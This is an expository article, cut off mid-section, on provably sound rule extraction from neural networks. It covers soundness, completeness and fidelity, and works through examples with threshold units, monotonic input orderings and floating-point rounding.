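# Provably sound rule extraction from neural networks: what soundness means and what it costs in rule-set size

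## What does it mean to turn a neural network into rules?

Rule extraction is the translation of a trained neural network into if-then rules that a person can read. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large collection of numbers, from which a reader gets little idea of how it will respond to a new input. A set of rules describes the same responses in simple logic. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a review of 89 papers, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) date the first method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s. Research then slowed, but it has revived in recent years along with the wider effort to make machine learning interpretable. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025) counted 132 extraction methods for neural networks and similar models, but found runnable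 software for only 27.

One motive for extracting rules from a network was to explain its decisions. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) complained that a trained network is a black box, and that it is hard to trust a system on real problems when nobody can work out why it decides as it does. They also wanted to reuse what a network had learned, because knowledge held as weights is difficult to move into another network and almost impossible to move into a different kind of system. Their test case was recognising promoters, the short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. Rules taken from the literature recognised none of the 53 promoters in their data. Towell and Shavlik built these rules into a network, trained it on examples, and then needed to get the corrected rules back out.

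Rules can also be used to check a network. Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, trained a network to predict the position of a robot arm's tip from its joint angles. Some joint settings would drive the arm into the table. One extracted rule was that the position is safe if the second joint angle is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°. This rule alone covered 17.1% of all possible joint settings. An engineer can compare such a rule with what is known about the arm. But the rule describes the network's prediction, so if the network models the arm badly, a correct rule about the network will be wrong about the arm. Ciatto and colleagues list finding such errors among the uses of extraction, along with finding inputs that a model gets right on unethical grounds.

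### Neurons, layers and truth values

A neuron, or unit, is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through an activation function, which determines the unit's output. In the simplest case the activation function is a switch. A unit of this kind, a threshold unit, is active exactly when the weighted sum reaches a fixed threshold θ:

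w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ

Here the x's are the inputs and the w's the weights. Many papers describe the same unit with a bias instead of a threshold. The bias is a constant that is added to the sum or subtracted from it before the result is compared with zero.

A feedforward network arranges units in layers. The input layer holds the data, one or more hidden layers transform it, and the output layer produces the answer. Values travel in one direction, so each unit's output depends only on earlier layers. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's answers on a set of examples are close to the desired ones.

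Turning numbers into logic means reading an active unit as "true" and an inactive one as "false". Some authors write these two states as 1 and 0, others as +1 and −1. Threshold units fit this reading exactly. Most trained networks do not, because the usual training methods need activation functions that change gradually. Towell and Shavlik used the logistic function, which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1, and assumed that every unit would be near one end or the other after training. They thought this was a mild assumption because the curve can be made steeper until it approximates a step. Where units settle at intermediate values, the true-or-false reading is an approximation, and its error carries over to rules that depend on it.

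Rules can use continuous inputs as well as true-or-false ones, because a comparison such as "the third joint angle is at most 27.3°" is itself true or false. A method can therefore treat the comparison as a single logical condition.

### Rules and rule sets

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, gives a compact definition. Write N(x) for the output of network N on input x. A rule is then a statement of the form

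φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x))

in which φ is a condition on the input alone and ψ a condition on the output alone. The rule applies to the network if the implication holds for every input x, and a single counterexample is enough to sink it.

In the rules that matter most here, φ is a list of literals joined by "and". A literal is a single condition, such as "A is true" or "A is false". The rule "if A is true and B is false, then the output is true" has two literals. Logicians write its condition as A ∧ ¬B, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

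One rule rarely describes a whole network, so extraction methods produce a rule set. The output is true if any rule fires, which makes the set an "or" of "and" conditions, called disjunctive normal form. Rule sets for a true-or-false output usually treat the output as false if no rule fires, so a missing rule is as much of an error as a mistaken one.

An "or" of "and"s can be a clumsy way to express a simple idea. The most common remedy is the M-of-N rule, which fires when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit with four inputs, p, q, r and s, whose weights are equal in size, with only the weight on s negative. Describing this unit takes four ordinary rules of three literals each. The single rule "3 of {p, q, r, not s}" is equivalent to those four and makes their common pattern clear. Plain "and" and "or" are special cases of M-of-N rules, written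 "N of N" and "1 of N". Some authors, including Wurm, also allow "exactly M" and "at most M".

### Querying a network and opening it up

Extraction methods differ in how much of the network they use. Pedagogical methods use only inputs and outputs. They query the network and build rules from its outputs. Decompositional methods extract rules from individual neurons and combine them into rules about the whole network. By Ciatto and colleagues' count, nearly half of all methods are pedagogical. Pedagogical methods can, in principle, work on any kind of model, whereas a decompositional method depends on the architecture it was built for.

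Researchers still commonly use this division. *Bern2Edge* (2026), a paper on deploying networks on small devices, lists the older method TREPAN as pedagogical because it queries the network and grows a decision tree from the outputs. DeepRED, which derives intermediate rules layer by layer, and the more scalable ECLAIRE count as decompositional. Thrun's method fits neither category because it uses the weights but produces rules that go straight from the network's inputs to its outputs, with no rules for the units in between. He left those out because in many networks a single hidden unit does not represent any clear logical idea, so a rule about it would mean little to a reader. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use a third label, "eclectic", for methods that examine the units but extract only input-output rules.

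The most naive pedagogical method is to run the network on every possible combination of input values and, whenever an output is active, write down a rule whose conditions match that combination exactly. *Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks* (Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger, 2007) demonstrates this on a small network with two inputs, A and B, four hidden units, and two outputs, G and H. Each input is either true or false, so there are four combinations. Output G is active when A is false and B is true, or when A is true and B is false, so it gets two rules. Output H is active for all four combinations and gets four rules, although the single rule "H is always true" would be equivalent.

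### One unit and its sixteen inputs

A decompositional method would begin instead with a single unit, and G is a convenient one. Its inputs are the hidden units C, D, E and F, each of which takes the value +1 (true) or −1 (false). The weights are 1 for C, 2 for D, 3 for E and 5 for F, and the threshold is 4. G is therefore active exactly when

C + 2D + 3E + 5F ≥ 4

Four inputs with two values each give sixteen cases.

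| C | D | E | F | Weighted sum | G | Rule from naive extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 11 | active | C ∧ D ∧ E ∧ F |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 9 | active | ¬C ∧ D ∧ E ∧ F |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 7 | active | C ∧ ¬D ∧ E ∧ F |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 5 | active | ¬C ∧ ¬D ∧ E ∧ F |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 5 | active | C ∧ D ∧ ¬E ∧ F |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 3 | inactive | |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | inactive | |
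| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | inactive | |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | inactive | |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | inactive | |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 | inactive | |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −5 | inactive | |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −5 | inactive | |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −7 | inactive | |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −9 | inactive | |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −11 | inactive | |

G is active in five cases, so naive extraction yields five rules of four literals each, twenty literals in all. Two shorter rules cover the same cases: "if E and F, then G" and "if C and D and F, then G". The first covers the top four rows of the table, and the second covers the first and fifth rows. Neither fires on any row where G is inactive. Bader and colleagues find this pair by searching over the weights, without writing out the table.

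In G, true is +1 and false is −1, so a false input lowers the sum. If false were 0, a false input would add nothing, and with the same weights and threshold, F alone would contribute 5 and switch the unit on. To describe the original G with zeros and ones, the threshold has to be raised to 7.5, because a ±1 input equals twice the 0-or-1 input minus 1, and the old sum is therefore twice the new sum, minus 11. Papers on rule extraction use both conventions, and a threshold has to be converted when moving between them.

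In the full network, A and B determine the values of all four hidden units, and F is active whatever A and B are, so only four of the table's sixteen rows can occur. A method that analyzes G in isolation must also cover the other twelve.

Listing every case is easy for a unit this small, but each additional binary input doubles the table, which has more than a million rows at twenty inputs. The promoter network of Towell and Shavlik takes 57 positions of DNA as input, each holding one of four nucleotides, which makes about 2 × 10³⁴ possible inputs. That is too many to list, and the resulting rules would be too many to read.

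### Truth to the network and brevity

Wurm describes an ideal rule set as sound, complete, small, and possible to find with an efficient algorithm. A rule set is sound if its predictions always match the network's output, and complete if every input has at least one rule that determines its output. It is small if it has few rules and they are short. Soundness and completeness together make the rules faithful to the network. Smallness makes them worth reading, but it conflicts with soundness and completeness.

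The conflict doesn't show in unit G, because the shorter rule set there is exactly as true as the longer one. Bader and colleagues also ran their method on three standard puzzles about robots with six attributes, such as head shape and colour, and found that the size of the rule set depends heavily on what the network has learned. For the class "head shape equals body shape, or the colour is red", they obtained four rules with at most two literals each. For the class "exactly two of the six attributes take their first value", which can be stated just as briefly in English, they obtained fifteen rules of six literals each. That number is unavoidable, because there are fifteen ways to choose two attributes out of six, and a rule set in "or of ands" form needs a separate rule for each.

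A richer language for conditions would help up to a point. For example, "exactly 2 of 6" is a single M-of-N rule. But if a condition may contain any weighted sum, the single rule "if C + 2D + 3E + 5F ≥ 4, then G" describes G correctly and completely on every input, yet only restates the unit, so a reader learns nothing from it that wasn't already in the weights. Towell and Shavlik recognized this problem when they described the task as keeping errors low "without simply rewriting the network as a set of rules".

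They accepted that their rules would miss some cases and wrongly include others. They argued that the only way to limit how extracted rules differ from a network of reasonable complexity is to copy every unit and all its links. Thrun instead kept only rules that he could prove. He wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description", and he questioned whether any technique would ever map arbitrary networks accurately into compact rule sets.

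## What does a soundness guarantee promise?

A sound rule has no exceptions: every input that meets its conditions gets the output the rule names. Wurm's definition, in which a condition φ on the input implies a condition ψ on the output, needs one more ingredient to cover all the cases in the literature. This is the domain X, the set of inputs for which the implication has to hold. A rule is sound for a network N on X if

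for every x in X: φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x))

Inputs that fail a rule's conditions do not affect whether the rule is sound. A rule whose conditions no input can meet, such as "if A is true and A is false, then the output is true", is therefore sound for every network.

### Testing rules on a single unit

The unit G is active when C + 2D + 3E + 5F ≥ 4. Bader and colleagues test a rule without going through all sixteen input combinations. They fix the inputs that the rule mentions and give every other input the value that lowers the sum, which produces the smallest sum possible while the rule's conditions hold. If this sum reaches the threshold, the rule has no counterexample.

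| Conditions for "G is active" | Smallest possible sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F | 5 − 1 − 2 − 3 = −1 | not sound |
| D ∧ F | 2 + 5 − 1 − 3 = 3 | not sound |
| E ∧ F | 3 + 5 − 1 − 2 = 5 | sound and minimal |
| C ∧ D ∧ F | 1 + 2 + 5 − 3 = 5 | sound and minimal |
| D ∧ E ∧ F | 2 + 3 + 5 − 1 = 9 | sound, not minimal |

F has the largest weight, but F alone doesn't guarantee that G is active, because the sum falls to −1 when C, D and E are all false. In a network with several layers, the worst case usually can't be found this easily, and proving that no counterexample exists can be very hard.

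The rule "if D and E and F, then G" is sound, but it would still be sound without D. Adding a condition to a sound rule can never make it unsound, since the longer rule applies to fewer inputs. Most sound rules are therefore shorter sound rules with unnecessary conditions added. A minimal sound rule becomes unsound if any one of its conditions is removed. Logicians call the conjunction of its conditions a prime implicant. To check that a rule is minimal, it is enough to test the conditions one at a time, because if two could be removed together, either could be removed alone.

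If two rules have the same conclusion and the conditions of one are a subset of the other's, the shorter rule subsumes the longer one and makes it redundant. For example, "E and F" subsumes "D and E and F" but not "C and D and F", which is minimal despite having three literals. A rule is minimal when none of its literals can be removed, even if a shorter rule exists.

### Complete, consistent and equivalent rule sets

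On its own, "if E and F, then G" is a sound rule set, but it misses one case. When C, D and F are true and E is false, the sum is 5 and G is active, yet the rule doesn't fire. A rule set is complete on a domain if it accounts for the network's output on every input in it. Adding "if C and D and F, then G" completes the set, as long as G counts as inactive when neither rule fires. A rule set that is both sound and complete is equivalent to the network, meaning that both give the same output on every input in the domain.

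Equivalent rule sets can differ in size, as G's five-rule and two-rule sets do. *Extracting Propositional Logic Programs From Neural Networks* (Mayer-Eichberger, 2006) gives four sets, with three to seven rules, for an output that is true unless its three inputs p, q and r all agree. The rules in the smallest set have the conditions "r and not p", "q and not r" and "p and not q". The largest set includes a rule that never fires because its condition is "p and not p".

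Soundness is often easier to keep than completeness. *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 2001) proves that its extraction algorithm is sound and complete for a class of networks called regular. The extension to general networks preserves only soundness.

Wurm defines two further properties that concern only the rules. A rule set is consistent if at least one network could satisfy all its rules, and exhaustive if it allows at most one output for each input. Sound rules are always consistent, because the network they came from satisfies them. But a rule set can be consistent and exhaustive without being sound. For example, "if F, then G is active" and "if not F, then G is inactive" never contradict each other and determine the output for every input, but the first rule is false of G.

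Inconsistency is still a useful warning. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) look for pairs of rules that have different outputs but can fire on the same input. In their example, one rule gives output 1 if, among other things, a person's weight is above 80. Another gives output 0 if size is above 120 and weight is below 85. A person with a weight of 82 can meet both sets of conditions. At least one of two such rules must be false of the model, and a logic solver can detect the conflict without running the model. Siala et al. found such conflicts among the rules produced by Anchor, a well-known tool that explains individual predictions.

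Wurm also proves a limit on exhaustive rule sets for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. If such a network has numerical outputs, a finite set of ordinary rules can specify them exactly only when the network computes a constant. This is because ψ is a condition on the output alone. A rule can state that the output lies between 2 and 3 when the input is in some region, but it can't state that the output rises as the input rises. Equivalence is therefore a realistic aim mainly for networks that output a class or a truth value.

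All these words have looser meanings elsewhere. Wurm avoided "fidelity" and "completeness" because authors often use them for agreement with the training data. In El Mekkaoui and colleagues' review, completeness is the share of input examples that the rules cover, and consistency is how much the rules' predictions stay the same when the network is retrained. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) use "soundness" for the average difference between a rule's predictions and the network's over a set of test inputs. One of their M-of-N rules, a "5 of 13" rule, has an error of 0.025%. In the strict sense, a rule is unsound if it implies even one conclusion that the network does not reach, however small its average error.

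### What happens when no rule fires

A default such as "otherwise false" saves writing rules for the false cases, but it also means that sound rules can give wrong answers.

Suppose a rule set has the single rule "if E and F, then G is active" and defaults to "inactive" otherwise. When C, D and F are true and E is false, it answers "inactive", but G is active. The written rule is still true. The mistake comes from the default, which amounts to a second rule, "if not both E and F, then G is inactive". That second rule is sound only if the written rules catch every active case, so a rule set with a default is right on every input only if its written rules are both sound and complete.

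An example from Odense and d'Avila Garcez shows how an error score can hide this. Their unit has two binary inputs with weights 1 and −0.5 and a bias of 1, and they describe it with the rule "active if x₁ is true or x₂ is false". They give the rule an error of 0.25 because it disagrees with the unit on one of the four input combinations. But the unit's sum never falls below 0.5, so the unit is always active and the rule is sound. The whole error comes from reading the rule as predicting that the unit is inactive for the remaining combination, where x₁ is false and x₂ is true.

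One alternative is to write sound rules for both outputs and have no default. "If not F, then G is inactive" is sound, because without F the sum can't exceed 1. This rule and "if E and F, then G is active" together cover twelve of the sixteen inputs. Neither rule applies to the other four, so a user has to run the network on them.

When a rule set needs a default, the choice of default matters. Suppose an engineer has sound but incomplete rules for the positions that a network classes as safe for a robot arm. If the default is "unsafe", a missing rule makes the arm avoid some positions that the network classes as safe. If the rules instead cover unsafe positions and the default is "safe", a missing rule could let the arm hit the table. Siala and colleagues show that a single query to a logic solver can determine whether a default ever applies.

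### Why high fidelity is not enough

Fidelity is the share of sampled inputs on which the rules and the network agree. It is easy to measure, but it describes a whole rule set on a particular sample, and an unsound rule can score higher than a sound one. With "inactive" as the default, the unsound rule "if F, then G" agrees with G on thirteen of the sixteen inputs, while the sound rule "if C and D and E and F, then G" agrees on twelve. On a sample in which E is always true, the unsound rule scores 100%.

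Rules that rarely apply are the hardest to judge this way. In a network with thirty binary features, a rule with ten literals applies to one input in 1,024, so a random sample of a thousand inputs will contain about one that tests it. Even an error on half the inputs the rule covers would lower the rule set's fidelity by only about 0.05 percentage points.

In *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022) argue that high fidelity on the training data may not carry over to new data in pedagogical extraction, and that users can't tell from a single average whether the rules match the network on the case at hand. They propose extracting a decision tree and giving each leaf its own fidelity estimate, with an interval showing the estimate's uncertainty. When they tried this on a network that predicts whether a molecule blocks a certain liver enzyme, some leaves almost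 certainly matched the network and others were doubtful. These estimates are much more informative than one overall figure, but they don't establish soundness, because they only estimate how often a rule holds and even a rule that holds 99% of the time is unsound.

Anchor shows how much the two standards can differ. An anchor is a set of feature values that is supposed to fix a prediction whatever values the other features take. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) points out that this is a claim about all inputs, which a solver can check. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) describes such checks on five datasets. On two of them, more than 99% of Anchor's explanations were too optimistic, meaning that they did not hold over the whole input space. The models were boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees, so the figure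 is not direct evidence about neural networks. It also doesn't measure how often each explanation fails, since a single counterexample is enough to class an explanation as too optimistic. Some of the counterexamples may also be inputs that could never occur.

### Which inputs count

Whether impossible inputs should count depends on the domain. The question comes up whenever a network takes categories as inputs, because the usual way to feed them in is one-hot encoding: one input for each possible value, with exactly one of them set to 1. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, illustrate their extraction method with a network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe. A tomato is red or yellow, and small, medium or big. The network has two hidden units:

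n₁ = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The network predicts "ripe" when n₁ + n₂ ≥ 1. For a yellow tomato, the sum in n₁ is at most −2 and the sum in n₂ is at most 0. Both units then give 0, so the rule "if yellow, then not ripe" is sound for all six possible tomatoes. But the network has five binary inputs and accepts all 32 combinations of them. If red, yellow and big are all set to 1, n₁ is 2 and n₂ is 3, and the network predicts "ripe". The rule is therefore unsound over all 32 combinations. Adding "not red" as a condition doesn't make it sound, because the network also predicts "ripe" when yellow, medium and big are all set to 1.

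In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) treat the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs, so a rule can cover them and still be sound. In one of their examples, a company's classifier chooses which students to interview based on which of four courses they have taken: logic, probability, artificial intelligence and knowledge representation. Over all sixteen combinations of courses, having taken knowledge representation is not enough for an interview. The minimal sound rules that mention the course also require either logic or probability. But the university lets students take knowledge representation only with logic or artificial intelligence, and artificial intelligence requires probability. Among the combinations the university allows, "took knowledge representation" is therefore a sound rule by itself.

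Gorji and Rubin prove that for every minimal sound rule on the full domain that applies to some possible input, there is a minimal sound rule on the restricted domain that is the same or shorter. The result depends on ignoring the impossible inputs. If one instead assumes the classifier rejects them all, the rules have to exclude them explicitly and can become longer.

A smaller domain gives shorter rules but a weaker guarantee. A rule that is sound on a large domain is sound on every part of it, so overlooking a real restriction only makes the rules longer. Assuming a restriction that doesn't hold can make a rule false on inputs that do occur. The restriction in a one-hot encoding is safe to assume because it follows from the encoding itself, and Bader and colleagues used it to simplify their rules for the robot puzzles. Restrictions inferred from data are riskier, because a combination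 missing from the training data may just be rare. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that most work on formal explanations assumes that every input is possible, and that finding the true restrictions is a major difficulty.

The domain also matters inside a network. The rule "if E, then G" is unsound for G in isolation. In the full network, however, F is always active, and E is active only when A is true and B is false. G's weighted sum is then 7, so the rule is sound.

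### Which network, and which arithmetic

A proof also applies to a particular version of the network. Reading trained units as true or false is usually an approximation, and a proof about the approximation may not hold for the original. Suppose a method reads any value above 0 as "true", and E and F are both 0.6 while C and D are −1. G's sum is then 1.8 + 3 − 1 − 2 = 1.8, which is below the required 4, so the rule "If E and F, then G" fails in the trained network even though it holds in the rounded one.

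Bader and colleagues reduce the gap by doubling the weights from time to time during training, which pushes the units' outputs towards −1 and +1. They stop once doubling no longer increases the error much. They then treat the units as threshold units, so their proof of soundness applies to the rounded network.

Bader and colleagues also sketch a more careful approach, which counts a unit as active only above some minimum value and uses that minimum in the calculation instead of +1. In the worst case for "E and F", both are at the minimum a and the other inputs are at −1, so the sum is 8a − 3. The rule is safe as long as a is at least 0.875. They expected this approach to preserve soundness but didn't know whether it would preserve completeness.

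Even a proof about the trained network itself usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because the format can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. Doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that, because of such effects, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic does not automatically hold for the deployed network. They conclude that none of the leading verification tools they know of guarantees the behaviour of deployed networks.

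Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic matters for guarantees that all images within a certain distance of a given image get the same class. Such a guarantee is a rule whose condition is closeness to the image. Murray searched for false guarantees on three ordinary image classifiers, using a certifier that analyzes them in exact arithmetic. The search found false guarantees for all three, but only at distances of about two millionths or less, and none at the distances people normally use.

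Murray then altered the network for handwritten digits by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the normal distance, but for 24 of them he found a nearby image that the network classified differently. Rounding is therefore a minor worry for an ordinary network unless a rule holds by a tiny margin, but it is more serious when the weights come from someone with a reason to cheat. Murray's remedy is to bound the rounding error and require a margin large enough to cover it, so the certifier approves somewhat fewer images.

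### True of the network, and no more

The rule "if yellow, then not ripe" is sound for Lal and Mithal's network even though some varieties of tomato are yellow when ripe, because soundness concerns the network's outputs rather than real tomatoes. The guarantee also holds only for one particular set of weights, so anyone who trains the network further has to prove the rule again.

A sound rule may apply to very few inputs. With binary inputs, each extra literal halves the number of inputs that a rule covers, and each rule from naive extraction covers exactly one input. Some rules that are provably true of a network would seem absurd to any expert, but they can be valuable because they reveal something wrong with what the network has learned.

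Odense and d'Avila Garcez warn that an exact description may contain too many rules for anyone to understand. Their "5 of 13" rule fits on one line, but expressing it as ordinary if-then rules takes 1,287 rules of five literals each.

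## How can sound rules be extracted by ordering a network's inputs?

Naive extraction queries the network on every possible combination of inputs, which makes it sound but impractical. In *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of their 2002 book *Neural-Symbolic Learning Systems*, Garcez, Broda and Gabbay note that a real application may need hundreds of inputs. They describe the challenge as querying only a few combinations while still ensuring that the rules are correct. Their solution is to order the combinations so that the network's output for one determines its output for many others. Garcez and colleagues first described the method in a 1998 report subtitled "a new approach", which became "a sound approach" in the 2001 journal version.

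The three authors wanted extraction to be one step in a longer cycle. An expert's rules are built into a network, the network learns from examples, and the revised rules are extracted for the expert to inspect and perhaps put in again. One use they had in mind was fault diagnosis, where a network detects a fault quickly and triggers safety procedures, and the extracted rules justify the alarm afterwards. Rules that the network does not follow cannot justify its alarm, so the authors called soundness the minimum requirement for any extraction method. This was a stricter position than Towell and Shavlik's, whose M-of-N method they partly built on.

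### The ordering

Each input can be written as the set of conditions that are true in it. With three inputs a, b and c, the set {b, c} means that b and c are true and a is false. One input lies below another if its set is contained in the other's, so {b} lies below {b, c}. Neither {a} nor {b, c} contains the other, so neither lies below the other. Mathematicians call an ordering that can leave pairs unranked in this way a partial order.

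The ordering becomes useful when the network is monotonic, meaning that switching an input from false to true can never switch the output from true to false. If the output is true for one input vector, it is true for every vector above it, and if it is false for one, it is false for every vector below it. A search can therefore skip those vectors. Garcez and colleagues use pruning rules based on their ordering to cut down the search, and separate simplification rules to shorten the resulting rule set.

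A network with only positive weights is always monotonic. Switching an input to true raises the sum in every hidden unit that receives it. The activation functions never fall as their sums rise, so the output unit's sum can't fall either. This reasoning holds for smooth activation functions as well as step functions, so hidden values such as 0.4 don't have to be rounded to true or false. The proof therefore covers the trained network itself, whereas Bader and colleagues' proof covers a version with rounded units.

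Some networks with negative weights can be handled in the same way. If c always lowers the output, we can flip it, ordering the inputs by "not c" instead of c, and the extracted rules will then contain "not c". This works when the combined effect along every route from c to the output is to lower the output, even if some weights on the route are positive. Suppose c lowers the first hidden unit and raises the second, while the output has a positive weight on the first and a negative weight on the second. Both routes lower the output, so flipping c is enough. A network with several outputs may need different flips for each, since an input can raise one output and lower another.

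Mayer-Eichberger notes that Garcez and colleagues' proof of soundness and completeness for regular networks applies only when the weights have a certain structure. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because a network could be active on every input queried so far and inactive on one that the search skipped. Although the search itself is pedagogical, it therefore has to rely on information about the weights to skip inputs safely.

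### A network with three inputs

A small network shows how the search works. Its inputs take the values +1 (true) and −1 (false), and it has two hidden units:

h₁ is active if a + b + c ≥ 1

h₂ is active if 2a + b ≥ 1

The output is active if at least one hidden unit is active. No weight is negative, so the network is monotonic.

| True inputs | a + b + c | 2a + b | Active hidden units | Output |
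|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −3 | −3 | none | inactive |
| c | −1 | −3 | none | inactive |
| b | −1 | −1 | none | inactive |
| a | −1 | 1 | h₂ | active |
| b, c | 1 | −1 | h₁ | active |
| a, c | 1 | 1 | h₁, h₂ | active |
| a, b | 1 | 3 | h₁, h₂ | active |
| a, b, c | 3 | 3 | h₁, h₂ | active |

A search from the bottom begins with all three inputs false and finds the output inactive. It then tries each input true on its own. The output is active for {a}, which also determines the output for {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c} without further queries. It is inactive for {b} and {c}. The search then tries {b, c}, the only combination left, and finds the output active. It makes five queries instead of eight and yields the rules "if a, then the output is active" and "if b and c, then the output is active".

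Neither rule mentions the inputs that were false in the query behind it. For example, a was false in the query {b, c}, so the query showed only that the output is active when b and c are true and a is false. Because of monotonicity, switching a to true can't turn the output off, so the rule holds whether a is true or false. Monotonicity therefore lets a single query produce a sound rule that covers several input combinations.

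The rules are complete because they cover every input on which the network is active. If we start from any such input and switch its true conditions to false one at a time, as long as the output stays active, we eventually reach an input that has no active input below it. The search finds every such lowest active input, so one of its rules covers the input we started from. Each rule is also minimal. For example, "b and c" can't be shortened to "b" and remain sound, because the network is inactive on {b}.

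The inactive answers also give sound rules. The output is inactive for {b}, so it is inactive whenever a and c are both false. It is also inactive for {c}, so it is inactive whenever a and b are both false. Together with the two rules for the active output, these rules cover all eight inputs, so the rule set needs no default. The four queries {a}, {b}, {c} and {b, c} are enough to establish all four rules. The first query was therefore unnecessary, although this can't be known in advance when searching from the bottom.

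The rules do not mention h₁ or h₂ because the search did not examine them. The unit h₁ is the M-of-N rule "2 of {a, b, c}", which is also sound as a rule about the output but misses the case where only a is true. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, uses the same function, "a, or b and c", to show that some functions a single unit can compute have no equivalent M-of-N rule. His unit has weights 2, 0.6 and 0.6 on inputs of 0 or 1, and is active when the weighted sum reaches 1. Since one unit is enough, the example network has more units than its task requires, which is easy to notice from the extracted rules.

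### How many queries the ordering saves

How much work the ordering saves depends on what the network computes. Suppose a monotonic network has 100 inputs and its output is active only when all of them are true. A search from the top finds the output active when every input is true and inactive for each of the 100 combinations with one false input. Because the network is monotonic, these 101 results determine the output for all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. A search from the bottom would find the output inactive for one combination after another and would not finish in practice, so the direction of the search can matter as much as the ordering.

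For some other functions, an ordering can skip far fewer queries. Take a network with 20 inputs that is active when at least 10 of them are true. Every combination with exactly 9 or 10 true inputs has to be queried, because its answer can't be inferred from the answers for all the other combinations. That makes 167,960 + 184,756 = 352,716 queries, about a third of the 1,048,576 combinations. An ordering can't avoid these queries while keeping both guarantees unless it uses more information about the weights.

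In the three-input example, the weight on b is at least as large as the weight on c in both hidden units, so replacing a true c with a true b never lowers either sum. Since the output is inactive for {b}, it must also be inactive for {c}, and three queries are enough instead of four. Bader and colleagues apply similar reasoning inside a single neuron.

One-hot inputs cause a different difficulty. This encoding turns the 57 DNA positions of the promoter problem into 228 binary inputs, exactly 57 of which are true for any real sequence. Any change to a sequence switches one input on and another off, so no real sequence lies below another, and the ordering can't be used to infer the network's output for one from its output for another. The ordering becomes useful only if the search also queries impossible inputs, such as one with two nucleotides specified and every other position blank. If a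 monotonic network is active for that input, it is active for every real sequence with those two nucleotides, so a rule requiring only those two is sound. However, a true rule that relies on every position being filled would fail this test, and the search would need longer rules.

### Inputs that push both ways

Training often destroys the structure that makes the ordering work. In *Introduction and Overview*, Garcez, Broda and Gabbay build a network from the rules "if a and b, then x", "if b and c, then x" and "if b, then y", with one hidden unit for each rule. None of these rules contains a "not", so positive weights suffice. Before training, they connect every input to every hidden unit and every hidden unit to every output so that the network can learn new rules, such as "if a and c, then x". Training can give the added connections positive or negative weights. The authors expected most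 trained networks to lose their neat structure and become non-regular.

Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, whose hidden units use the smooth function tanh. This function rises from −1 to +1:

h₁ = tanh(a − b − 1)

h₂ = tanh(b − a − 1)

The output is active if h₁ + h₂ ≥ −0.3. When a is true and b is false, h₁ is about 0.762 and h₂ about −0.995, so their sum is −0.233 and the output is active. The output is also active when b is true and a is false. When a and b agree, both hidden units are at −0.762, their sum is −1.523, and the output is inactive. Changing a from false to true raises h₁ and lowers h₂, so flipping cannot make the network monotonic.

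If the ordering is used here anyway, a search from the bottom finds the output active for {a} and for {b} and skips {a, b}. It returns the rules "if a, then active" and "if b, then active", which are both false when a and b are both true. A search from the top starts with {a, b}, where the output is inactive, so it treats the output as never active and returns no rules. Mayer-Eichberger writes that the method loses both soundness and completeness on arbitrary networks. That is true of this direct search, but Garcez and colleagues use a different procedure for non-regular networks.

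They split the network into parts, which makes the method decompositional. Each weight in a unit has one sign, so the unit is monotonic once the inputs with negative weights are flipped. In the example, a always raises h₁ and b always lowers it, so applying the ordering to h₁ alone gives the rule "if a and not b, then h₁ is active". The output is also a single unit, with h₁ and h₂ as its inputs. A network with one hidden layer, the kind they concentrated on, therefore always splits into parts that the ordering can handle.

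### Joining the parts cautiously

The difficult step is combining the rules. Garcez, Broda and Gabbay warn that a network does not behave like the combination of its parts. For example, in a network with smooth units, a rule for the output may use +1 as the value for "h₁ is active", even though h₁ never gets above 0.762.

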